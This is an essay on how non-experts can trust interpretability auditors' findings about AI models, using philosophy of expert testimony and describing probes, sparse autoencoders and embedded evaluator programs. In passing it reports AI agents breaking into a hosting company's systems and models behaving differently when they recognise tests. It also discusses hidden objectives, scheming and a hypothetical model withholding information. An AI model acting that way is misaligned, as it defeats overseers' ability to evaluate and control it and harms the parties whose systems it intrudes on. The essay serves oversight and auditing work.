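# Delegated verification of AI systems and the regress of trusting interpretability auditors

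## How a finding about a model's internals reaches the people who rely on it

Delegated verification means relying on specialists to examine what one cannot examine oneself. Investors depend on it for company accounts, and shoppers for the safety of food. In the case of AI, an outside auditor examines a model, or the company that built it, and reports a conclusion that officials, company boards and citizens then act on. Some of the auditor's evidence may come from inside the model, from the numbers computed while it produces an answer. Very few people can interpret such evidence, and those who must act on it seldom can.

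### Looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that turns input text into output text through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers design the training process, which sets the numbers that determine what the network does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations rather than only its outputs. Researchers work mostly with activations, the intermediate numbers that the network produces for a given input.

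Most testing of AI models doesn't examine the activations. The tester writes questions or scenarios, runs the model on them and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access, and contrasts it with white-box access, which also lets an auditor read the activations, inspect the model's parameters and retrain it. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. It argues against relying on outputs alone because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described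 a newer worry, that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

Analysts rely largely on three techniques to examine a model's internals. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a single concept in the model's activations. The analyst labels a set of texts, for example as deceptive or not deceptive, runs the model on them, records the activations and fits the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then score new texts. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, likens the approach to brain imaging that matches regions of activity to mental states. Like brain imaging, a probe detects only a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can score well on activations that have no influence on the model's output, and that it can find only a concept that somebody thought to label.

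A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train, without labels, to re-describe a model's activations. They use it because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and the second layer rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list, called a latent, should ideally stand for one concept. An analyst or another AI model then guesses what a latent stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly. Some information is lost in the rebuilding. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 that used an autoencoder with 16 million latents. When the experimenters replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, the model predicted text only as well as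 one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

An intervention tests whether a component that looks important really is. The analyst switches it off or turns it up, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If a probe has found a "deception" direction and the model still deceives after the analyst removes it, the direction was a by-product of the deception.

### One sentence and seven stations

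Suppose a company has built a new model and an official must decide whether to permit its use in public services. She is capable and conscientious but has no training in machine learning. An outside auditor has sent her a letter that includes the sentence "We found no sign of a hidden objective."

A hidden objective is a goal that the model pursues covertly and that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such conduct, calls it "scheming" in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Subversion means attempts by a model to undermine the people and systems that control it. Apollo says a developer must be able to show four things about subversion: training did not reward it, strong tests found no tendency towards it, it never happened while the company used the model internally, and monitors would detect reasoning that led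 to it. The sentence in the letter might rest on evidence for all four or for only part of one.

The finding reached the official through a verification chain, the series of people, tools and institutions between the thing examined and the person who acts on it. Here the chain runs from the model through the tool, the analyst, the audit organisation and the summary letter to the official, and from her to the public.

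A finding starts when someone chooses which model to examine. A developer saves many versions, or checkpoints, during training, and outsiders have usually received only the last one, shortly before release. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An interpretability tool also receives activations from only certain layers on certain texts, so its output does not show what the other layers, texts and versions would have produced.

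The analyst sees scores and labelled latents. If no latent for "concealing a goal" activates, either the model has no such goal or the autoencoder has no such latent, and the display looks the same in both cases. The analyst may also rely on a second AI model to read the evidence. When investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from another organisation examined the Hugging Face break-in, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments to review. According to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models read the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The material was written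 logs rather than activations, but an analyst who has an AI model label a million latents depends on that model in the same way.

The analyst passes an interpretation to the rest of the audit organisation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists among the field's main difficulties how to tell an explanation that matches the model's computation from one that a human has imposed on it. Researchers work through rounds of guesses and experiments, but their papers rarely show more than the final description, as Sharkey and colleagues observe. The director who signs for the firm therefore reads an account that omits the abandoned guesses. She could have a second analyst repeat the work, but that would take most of the original effort again.

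A contract limits how much of the firm's full report can appear in the letter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as outside assessors, called embedded evaluators. One of them, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may tell the public that a restriction affected its conclusions, though readers may still not know what was left out.

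Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees say in discussion unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, a restriction quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire, an interpretability firm, will analyse model internals. Its work is intended mainly for readers inside OpenAI, though it will also publish some findings.

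Some of this loss is deliberate and defensible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends redacted or summarised reports for outsiders and full reports for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, because details of a model's safeguards can help an attacker. Whether the official gets the full report depends on her legal position. Even the full report describes the model in technical terms such as layers and latents.

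The short version doesn't tell her how often this examination would catch a hidden objective if there were one, which she badly needs to know. Suppose she put the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the method catches nine real cases in ten, "no sign" should lower her estimate to about 1 per cent. If it catches half, her estimate should fall to about 5 per cent, and if it catches one in ten, only to 9 per cent. The sentence in the letter is the same in all three cases. She also needs to know the date of the audit, because Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds.

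By the time the decision reaches the public, "we found no sign" can easily have become "independent experts found it safe". A citizen who checks the announcement soon finds that specialists disagree. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reported that an OpenAI manager described the assessors' access under the programme as deep, while Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, called its scope very narrow. Transluce had first-hand knowledge when it wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, but the citizen still cannot tell how much the missing access matters.

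### Competence, honesty and coverage

A reported finding deserves belief only if every party in the chain can recognize a fault when it encounters one (competence), reports what it finds (honesty), and has looked in the right places (coverage). A party can fail at any one of these while meeting the other two.

An auditor can also miss a problem through lack of competence. Suppose it has the right version of the model, access to every layer and all the time it wants, and reports everything it finds, but trained its sparse autoencoder on ordinary web text. Sharkey and colleagues describe research in which autoencoders trained on such data generally lacked good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had them. If a hidden objective is like refusal in this respect, the auditor will miss it.

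An audit can also fail through dishonesty. An analyst finds a latent that activates whenever a text mentions human oversight, and intervening on it changes the model's behavior. The firm, hoping for another contract, reports no sign of a hidden objective. People can also rig the tools. Casper and colleagues cite work in which adversaries exploited explanation methods for black-box systems to produce misleading explanations of harmful decisions. For a tool, honesty means that the output reflects what is in the model and that nobody has arranged for it to show something else.

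One recorded case shows how limited time can reduce an evaluation's coverage. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra before its release. It received four, as NPR reported from SecureBio's own disclosure. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and said so publicly. Nothing in the episode counts against its skill or candour, and its disclosure lets readers give the result less weight, which they could not have known to do from a one-line summary.

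The official has to meet the same conditions. She must understand the letter's limits, ask about the uses she is about to permit, and repeat those limits when she announces her decision.

### What kind of document the letter is

The sentence "we found no sign of a hidden objective" could appear in four kinds of document, each from a different party. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Running a probe over a thousand transcripts is an evaluation, whoever does it. In an audit, which is broader, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit usually includes evaluations, and the auditor should also check whether they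 were the right ones.

Companies also have internal audit teams. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard these teams' audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely release the results. For the official's purposes, an auditor is a person or organisation outside the developer.

A certificate shows that a system passed an examination, but not how thorough the examination was. For example, under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment and carry a CE label before sale. In certain cases, the assessment is done by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. A developer's self-report, by contrast, is often long and detailed, but only the developer vouches for it. It usually takes the form of a system card, a document that companies publish with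 a new model and that often includes test results, sometimes with little explanation of how the testers reached them.

Of these, the audit could give the official the most assurance, because it puts a party with no stake in the model between her and the developer. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how little the auditor has to take the company's word. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out any material deception by the company. The scale does not measure how far the official depends on the auditor.

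Someone who commissions an audit because she cannot check a claim by the developer's specialists receives another claim about the same activations, this time from the auditor's specialists, and must decide whether to believe them. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem. The question is whether the auditor spares her the task of judging experts or leaves her to judge the experts who did the checking.

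## How a non-specialist can choose between experts

The difficulty is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the question its modern form. A novice needs an answer from a specialised field, but two apparent experts contradict each other, and she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. Experts can judge one another by comparing opinions, but the novice has no opinions in the field, or none that she trusts enough to use in this way.

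Goldman was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's trust in an expert is at least partly blind. The layperson usually doesn't know all of the expert's reasons for her conclusion, can't judge how well they support it, and hasn't heard most of the objections to them. Hardwig still thought that laypeople could gain knowledge by trusting the right expert, but on his account they have no good reason to choose that expert over a rival. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, infers that on this account laypeople are lucky when they choose well.

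In reply, Goldman argued that a person who lacks an expert's reasons can still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. Suppose your eyes are shut and someone nearby is describing the make and colour of each passing car. You would probably believe him. If you then open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you will stop believing him, even if you know nothing about cars. A juror can likewise find out whether an eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. It is harder to find equivalent checks for experts, whose claims a novice often couldn't verify even if she were standing beside them.

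### What a novice can check

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric statements, which she can. If an auditor writes that a certain latent activated on 40 of 1,000 transcripts, the statement is esoteric for the official who receives the letter. The statement that the auditor had the model for five days is exoteric, since she can ask to see the dates. A statement in plain language can still be esoteric. The official understands the words "the model has no hidden objective" but can't find out whether they are true.

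Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can seldom have what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, which is accepting a conclusion because one has good grounds for the premises and sees that they support it. Indirect argumentative justification relies on how the expert argues. Suppose one expert answers every point her opponent makes, and he answers none of hers. A novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but can reason that superior knowledge best explains the performance and that the expert who has it is more likely to be right. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign, and gives even less weight to speed and fluency because a well-coached witness has those too.

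Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the position of the person hearing it, and that position can change. Goldman's example is a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether the forecast was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer makes many such forecasts and they keep coming true, a novice can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, without learning any astronomy.

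Repairs provide the same kind of evidence. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can see that it runs again after an engineer works on it. Goldman argues that luck is a poor explanation for an expert's success when there were very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine from tens of thousands. Once novices have checked a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouch for.

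He lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments the experts present, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts" (including degrees and professional accreditation), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records might well be the best source.

### Two auditors and one model

Suppose the official who received the letter about a hidden objective now receives a second letter. The firm that found no sign of a hidden objective is called Alder. A rival, Birch (both firms are invented), has examined the same version of the model and reports a latent that activates when a text mentions replacing the model with a newer one. When Birch's analysts turned the latent up, the model began to withhold information from its users, which Birch considers evidence of a hidden objective. Alder replies that the latent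 responds to science fiction about robots, and that almost any latent will make a model behave oddly if an analyst turns it up far enough.

The official can start by checking whether each firm answers the other's arguments. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, uses the term "dialogic irrationality" for repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. The official could spot this without technical knowledge. In Anderson's example, a critic of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists the series of fossils that leads to modern whales, and the critic merely repeats that there are none. If Alder had ignored Birch's experiment and repeated its own conclusion, the official could fairly have held that against Alder.

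But Alder did respond. As Anderson recognises, a reply can look like a rational answer and still be false, for example if the critic said that two of the whale fossils were reptiles. To judge the reply about science fiction, the official would have to study the texts that activate the latent and know how far an analyst can turn up a latent before the result means nothing. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate carries much weight as evidence. A novice can count objections and replies, but a quack may produce as many as an expert. Counting only the good objections and correct replies would be more reliable, but only an expert could do it. Experimenters can measure how often lay judges go wrong by staging debates on questions to which the experimenters know the answers.

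The official might next ask other firms. Suppose four of them side with Alder and none with Birch. Goldman warns against just counting opinions, because another opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers agree with him either way, so their agreement adds no evidence. Without specialist knowledge, the official can still ask whether the four firms examined the model themselves or only read Alder's report, and whether they all used Alder's autoencoder. If they trained their own autoencoders by the same published method, she can't tell how much the shared method matters.

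Levy shows how general this difficulty is. Scientists constantly rely on one another's findings, usually with good reason, but the right amount of reliance differs between fields, so only someone who knows the field can tell healthy reliance from herding. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. A citizen with a passing interest in AI can do that, but an official with a deadline has to permit or refuse the model, and either choice has consequences.

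Credentials are easier to look up. Anderson ranks people who testify on a scientific question in eight levels, from laypeople, through science graduates and researchers in other fields, to leaders of the relevant field. The official might find that Birch's chief analyst has published widely cited work on autoencoders and that Alder's has not. This is worth knowing, but a researcher can be good at inventing methods and careless in applying them to a particular model. Grundmann adds that certificates and awards mainly reflect past expertise, and that surveys and controversial papers attract many citations. Levy finds excellent credentials on both sides of lasting disputes. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. If the official asks a professor which firm is better, she then has to decide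 whether the professor is a good judge of firms.

She can probably learn most about the firms' interests, because she can find out who paid for each report and who is likely to pay for the next. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to sponsor research on their more promising drugs, but the gap is still large enough to give a reader reason to ask about funding.

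Both firms have something to gain. Alder hopes for more work from the developer, while Birch depends on donors who worry about AI and may reward alarming results. Levy points out that a novice can see such interests on both sides of many disputes but cannot reliably judge which of them distorts more. Comparing the firms would also not reveal a bias they share. According to Goldman, researchers competing for money and recognition may habitually exaggerate to outsiders how much their evidence proves. Alder and Birch disagree about the latent, but both earn their living from the belief that latents can reveal a model's objectives.

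Track records would be the most helpful evidence, but the firms don't have any. A finding that a model has a hidden objective may become checkable later, for example if the model is caught pursuing it. A finding of "no sign" can't be settled on a known date, as the prediction of an eclipse can. A model that behaves well for a year may have no hidden objective, or it may have one that circumstances haven't yet brought out. Alder could therefore be wrong many times before anyone outside the field noticed, and Birch could always say that its warning had not come true yet.

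### Creating trust and extending it

Levy agrees that Goldman's five criteria are appropriate and that people already use them. But he denies that we could point to them to show that one novice trusts well and another badly. In his view, they only extend trust from sources a person already relies on to new ones.

He reaches this conclusion by asking what happens when someone challenges a novice's use of a criterion. Suppose the official believes Alder because four other firms agree with it, and a critic says the firms all copy one another. Or suppose she believes Birch because Alder wants more work from the developer, and the critic says Birch's donors are just as corrupting. To defend her choice, she has to answer the critic, which requires detailed knowledge of how the field works, and she turned to the criteria because she lacked that knowledge.

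Levy compares a novice who decides between experts to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who settles questions in a field that is not her own. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses trespasses if she rules on whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Several philosophers treat such judgements as unreliable even though trespassers are highly trained. Levy concludes that the novice's verdict is at least as unreliable, because she has less training than a trespasser, and that she has reason to doubt it once she realises how she reached it.

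Most people, he thinks, rely on sources they already trust instead of applying the criteria. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust people with degrees from them, and someone who trusts a newspaper will trust the experts it quotes. Neither the average Fox News viewer who hears a professor cast doubt on climate change nor the average *New York Times* reader who sees climate scientists quoted has checked those experts' records. Both respond sensibly to a caption or a job title, but they reach different conclusions because they started from different sources. Applying the criteria more conscientiously wouldn't help the one who started from a bad source. The criteria are therefore least useful to the people who need them most, those who have no idea whom to trust and those who already trust the wrong side.

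Levy would rather improve the signals people follow than train people to examine experts. As societies grew, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, and governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to vouch for goods and credit. He wants similar arrangements for expertise, so that the institutions people trust endorse true claims more often. If the official preferred Alder because a national standards body had accredited it, she would be relying on the standards body, and how that body chose whom to accredit would matter a great deal.

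The eclipse is the hardest case for Levy. A person who watches the sky darken over Santa Fe at the predicted time needs only her own eyes and some assurance that the forecast was made beforehand, so she doesn't have to trust any institution. Levy answers that disputes don't persist when a track record is this easy to read, so track records can't do more to settle the disputes that remain. That is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades, but much less so for a field so new that nobody has compiled the records. Alder may lack a track record only because no one has tested it, in which case the official could still learn something from a test.

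Goldman's aim was also more modest than this criticism suggests. He asked whether a novice could justifiably give one expert more credence than another, which is easier than deciding who is right. Learning that the developer paid for Alder's report can justify such a difference in credence. Levy himself accepts that sensitivity to such facts adds some value, though not the kind or amount Goldman wanted. Even a small change in confidence could be enough for the official to delay approval until another firm has repeated Birch's experiment.

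Anderson claims more for lay judgement, because she wants to show that a democracy can base policy on science that its voters can't assess. She asks whether someone with a high-school education and access to the Web could find out whom to believe about climate change, and goes through the search herself. Googling "global warming" led first to Wikipedia. Its linked articles described a 2007 report in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together leading climate scientists, gave a probability of at least 90 per cent that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. They also described a survey of the scientific literature in which three-quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, a quarter took no position, and none rejected it.

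Many Americans still disagreed with the scientists. Anderson blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose testimony is inconvenient for their values. She does not think they lack the ability to judge. Levy argues that Anderson's search succeeds because the person making it already trusts Wikipedia, peer review and the panel. A reader who believes scientific journals shut out dissenters will discount all that evidence, and it would take expertise to show her that she is wrong. Levy seems right about the committed sceptic. But many people who look something up have not taken a side, and a few minutes of searching would lead them to the right answer.

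The same method would help the official less. Climate science has a large literature by researchers who can check one another's work, whereas only two firms have examined her model in any depth. Anderson counts it against a scientist if he refuses to share data without good reason. An auditor whose contract limits what it may publish, as Transluce's does, has a reason, but its findings still don't get the scrutiny that makes a scientific consensus worth following. The official could use Anderson's method on a more general question, such as how reliable autoencoders are, and give both letters more or less weight accordingly.

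Agreement among experts is good evidence, but Grundmann finds any appeal to it circular, because a layperson must first know who the experts are. He recommends that she begin by trusting science as an institution, because it normally selects trained people, admits rival views and rewards rigour. She should then follow the majority of scientists. She should withdraw her trust if she learns that these standards have failed, as they did under Lysenkoism, the state-backed biology of Stalin's Soviet Union. This is the kind of trust that Levy describes, with conditions attached. A commercial auditor that depends on a developer for access and can't publish freely meets fewer of these conditions than a university department.

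All of these proposals assume a novice who wants the right answer and has no stake in what it is. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that real novices are neither uniformly competent nor unbiased. They draw on Hugo Mercier's review of the psychological evidence, which found that people do consider a source's past performance, its incentives and the majority view, much as Goldman recommends. People also check whether a message fits what they already believe. An official whose minister has promised to launch the new service in the spring may find Alder's letter the more plausible one before she applies any criterion.

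### Whether interpretability is a cognitive island

In some fields it takes an expert to evaluate an expert. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls these fields cognitive islands. By this definition, a field is an island if outsiders have no test of expertise that they can use themselves, and the field has no link to another field where they do. Car repair is not an island, because the customer can see whether the car starts. Morality and art are more plausible candidates.

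Nguyen thinks novices can sometimes find a good expert on a cognitive island, a field where it takes expertise to recognize expertise, but that they run a special risk there. A novice's mistaken beliefs may lead them to choose bad experts, who then reinforce those beliefs. He calls this a runaway echo chamber. A government agency could fall into one if it learned what a good audit looks like from its first auditor and then used that standard to choose all the others.

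Parts of interpretability clearly fail the first condition. An analyst can predict that a model will stop refusing harmful requests when she switches off a certain component, and the official can watch whether it does. Nguyen counts practical feats, such as hitting a target or building a machine, as tests, so the official doesn't have to understand the analyst's explanation. But such a demonstration mainly shows that the analyst can control the model. Levy makes a similar point about garages. If your new brake pads work, you have evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing.

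Outsiders can often see whether a product works in other parts of machine learning, but this gives them little help in choosing between interpretability experts. Developers seldom understand the mechanisms of the models they build, so a good record in building models is weak evidence of skill in explaining them.

The claim that a new model has no hidden objective is the hardest for a non-specialist to assess. A tester can plant an objective in another model and see whether the auditor finds it, and an official can read that result for herself. But whether the auditor's success tells her anything about the new model depends on how closely the planted objective resembles one that arises unintentionally in training, which only specialists can judge. So the official can check some interpretability work herself, but she would still need a specialist to connect it to the claim she cares about.

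### When good track records mislead

If track records are the best evidence, publishing them all might solve most of the problem. Huang's *Track Records* tests this idea with a computer simulation in which every agent can see everyone's complete and accurate record. The agents represent scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every agent predicts the next toss, tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, with some error. Some agents make larger errors than others, so some really are better than others.

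Each agent also listens to the agents with the best records so far. How many she listens to varies from agent to agent, between 5 and 50 per cent of the group. Her belief in each possible value combines what she hears with what she has seen:

new belief = (1 − *c*) × average belief of her chosen informants + *c* × belief based on her own toss

The number *c* lies between 0 and 1 and also differs between agents. An agent with *c* = 1 ignores everyone else, and one with *c* = 0 relies on others entirely. Huang scores each prediction as 1 minus the square of the error, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and an agent's track record is her average score. For example, an agent who gives heads a 30 per cent chance scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads.

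Huang compared this group with one whose members ranked each other by track record but formed their beliefs from their own tosses alone. She averaged the results of 600 runs of 100 steps each. Listening to the agents with the best records made the group less accurate overall. It also made the agents whom others consulted most less reliably the ones with the most accurate beliefs. An outsider who followed the most prestigious members of the group would therefore have done worse.

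After only a few tosses, some agents have excellent records by chance, and others start to copy their beliefs. Opinions then converge, and even a long record becomes of little use for telling agents apart. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, for example, agents who believe 70 per cent and 72 per cent will have almost the same scores. When Huang made the agents wait until they had seen 50 tosses before listening to others, their accuracy improved greatly. Recognition at first matched accuracy as well as it did in the group that never listened, but matched it less well as opinions converged. Having half of the agents choose their informants at random also helped, but less, because they sometimes listened to agents with poor records.

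Huang acknowledges that a simulation about coins can't show that any real field has gone wrong in this way. Its result also depends on how people learn. In a model by Bruner and Holman that she discusses, agents learn slowly, by trial and error, whom to consult and how many people to consult, and the reliable agents do end up with the influence. She thinks real science probably lies between the two models.

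AI auditing looks more like the early steps of her simulation than the late ones, because records are short and it is hard to wait for longer ones. Suppose ten firms have no skill. Each examines three models and says whether each model has a hidden objective, with an even chance of being right each time. The probability that at least one firm gets all three right is about 74 per cent. If the other firms then adopt its methods, the official will see a perfect record and wide agreement, neither of which is evidence of skill.

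Goldman's point about guessing suggests a better test. A firm can easily guess whether a model has a hidden objective, but it is unlikely to guess what the objective is, because there are so many possibilities. A firm that names the right one has probably detected it. But someone who knows the objective has to mark the firm's answer, and the official would have to take that person's word for it.

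## The regress argument, premise by premise

The person who marks the firm's answer is another specialist, so the official needs a reason to trust the marker too. Someone could argue that the need for such reasons never ends, as follows.

1. Relying on a finding is justified only if one is justified in thinking its source reliable.
2. Whether an interpretability auditor is reliable is itself a question for specialists.
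3. So a non-specialist needs a further specialist to vouch for the auditor.
4. The same holds of that specialist, and of anyone who vouches for him.

Hence no finite chain of specialists is enough to justify relying on the finding.

A source is reliable here if it meets the conditions of competence, honesty and coverage. The official will stop hiring specialists at some point, and the worry is that wherever she stops, she has no grounds for believing the last one, on whom her confidence in all the others depends. The conclusion also requires that specialists can't provide those grounds by vouching for one another in a circle.

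A parallel argument would apply to doctors and bridge engineers, whom most people trust with good reason. So at least one premise is probably too strong.

### Believing people by default

People drink water from a treatment plant they have never visited and eat cereal from a company they know nothing about. The sociologist Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, points out that we depend on strangers in this way dozens of times a day. If premise 1 is true, most of this reliance is unjustified, because hardly anyone has checked the plant or the company.

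The philosopher Tyler Burge would reject premise 1. In a 1993 paper that Goldman discusses, Burge proposed that if someone presents a statement as true and you understand it, you are entitled to accept it unless you have stronger reasons not to. He called this the Acceptance Principle. Entitlement in this sense is weaker than justification, because you can be entitled to a belief without having any reason for it. You don't even need to have noticed that people usually tell the truth. Richard Foley takes a similar view. Both were trying to avoid a sceptical result, since nobody seems to have personally checked enough statements to establish that other people are generally reliable.

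Goldman isn't convinced that we need such a principle. A small child who hears "cat" can often see both the cat and the speaker looking at it. Her earliest experience is therefore of people talking about things they are in a position to know, which might be enough evidence for trusting them later. Goldman doesn't press this suggestion, and his main point doesn't depend on it. He argues that what you know about a speaker can strengthen or destroy your entitlement to believe him. If a passer-by tells you a sophisticated mathematical proposition, you have more reason to believe him if you know he is a mathematics professor than if he is a nine-year-old.

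The principle has other critics. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's argument that the principle's basis does not depend on experience, and raises three doubts about that argument. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objects that Burge provides no adequate way to tell a legitimate appeal to authority from a fallacious one. That would be a serious gap for anyone who receives letters from auditors, since a worthless audit can look as official as a good one.

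Suppose, though, that Burge is right and the official has only Alder's letter. She could believe it if she had no stronger reason for doubt. But she knows that Alder hopes for more work from the developer, and that interpretability researchers warn that their tools can miss things. Once Birch's letter arrives, her default right to believe Alder no longer helps her. As Goldman observes, a listener may have some initial right to believe each of two experts, but she can't be entitled, all things considered, to believe both when they contradict each other.

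So premise 1 is too strong as a claim about everybody, but it is roughly true of the official. The argument needs only the weaker claim, which Burge could accept, that someone with a real reason to doubt a source needs a reason to think it reliable before she relies on it.

### Checking the source without checking the finding

Premise 2 is easier to attack, because judging a source is a different task from judging what it reports. The exoteric facts, such as how long Alder had the model and who paid, help the official judge whether Alder was honest and looked in the right places. They are much less useful for judging whether Alder would recognise a hidden objective if it came across one.

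People who can't judge an expert's results often rely on rules about how the expert must work, and Shapiro describes whole professions that operate this way. A doctor must carry out a pregnancy test before performing a routine abortion, and company directors must look into what their company is worth before they vote to sell it. In one case she cites, directors accepted a $688 million takeover after a hasty two-hour meeting, and the Delaware Supreme Court held them liable for damages. The court did not need to decide what the company was worth to see that the directors had skipped a basic step.

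Similar rules could require interpretability auditors to examine the version that the developer will release, record the explanations they tried and abandoned, and say which layers they left out. An official could check all of this. But Shapiro calls this kind of compliance a minimal standard, and notes that it leaves plenty of room for bad decisions, botched repairs and audits that fail to detect fraud. An interpretability auditor could likewise follow every rule and still miss the objective.

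Rules about procedure can also change what the expert does. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who wrote in 1996 that an audit is "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, auditors and the people they audit negotiate what will count as acceptable evidence, and organisations rearrange their work to produce it. Verma and colleagues also cite Pentland, who wrote in 1993 that auditing turns something inherently untrustworthy into a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with. That comfort may be deserved, but an audit can produce it even when the agreed evidence has little to do with the danger.

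The philosopher Onora O'Neill saw this happening in British public services. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she borrows Power's phrase "audit explosion" for the spread of auditing from finance into schools, hospitals and universities. She argues that officials chose indicators because they were easy to measure and control, and that the indicators then changed how people worked. For example, a school has a reason to choose an examination board that sets easier papers even if its syllabus is worse, and a hospital has a reason to concentrate on procedures that shorten its waiting list faster even if other patients matter more.

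An interpretability firm could respond to the same kind of incentive. Suppose the official's department judges auditors by the share of latents they have labelled, because anyone can check a percentage. Alder labels 95 per cent of them, mostly with an AI model. The official can confirm the figure and will probably find it reassuring. But an outward sign is evidence of competence only to the extent that incompetent firms tend to lack it, and an incompetent firm could have reached 95 per cent just as easily.

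The official often has to ask someone in the field which signs incompetent firms lack, so a weaker version of premise 2 still holds. A non-specialist can collect a good deal of evidence about an auditor by herself, but she needs specialist help mainly to judge competence and to work out how much some of her evidence is worth.

### Whether the voucher has to be a specialist

An institution with the power to punish could vouch for an auditor. Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM take this view in "The Sanction of Authority". According to the university's announcement of the paper, *Research explores promoting public trust in AI* (2021), they argue that the public doesn't have to understand AI to trust it. People only need to know that someone with the right skills is examining it and can impose sanctions if it causes harm or is likely to. Knowles says she is certain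 that the public can't determine whether individual AI systems are trustworthy, and that keeping AI honest isn't the public's responsibility. Richards compares AI with food, aviation and medicines, which people seldom worry about because they trust a system that regulates these industries and punishes breaches of safety rules.

The paper recommends detailed documentation of how developers build and test their systems, and uses IBM's own AI Factsheets as an example. Knowles warns against giving such documents to the public as a reason for trust. She says that if specialists don't take on the work of oversight, the documents will end up like terms and conditions, which nobody really reads or understands.

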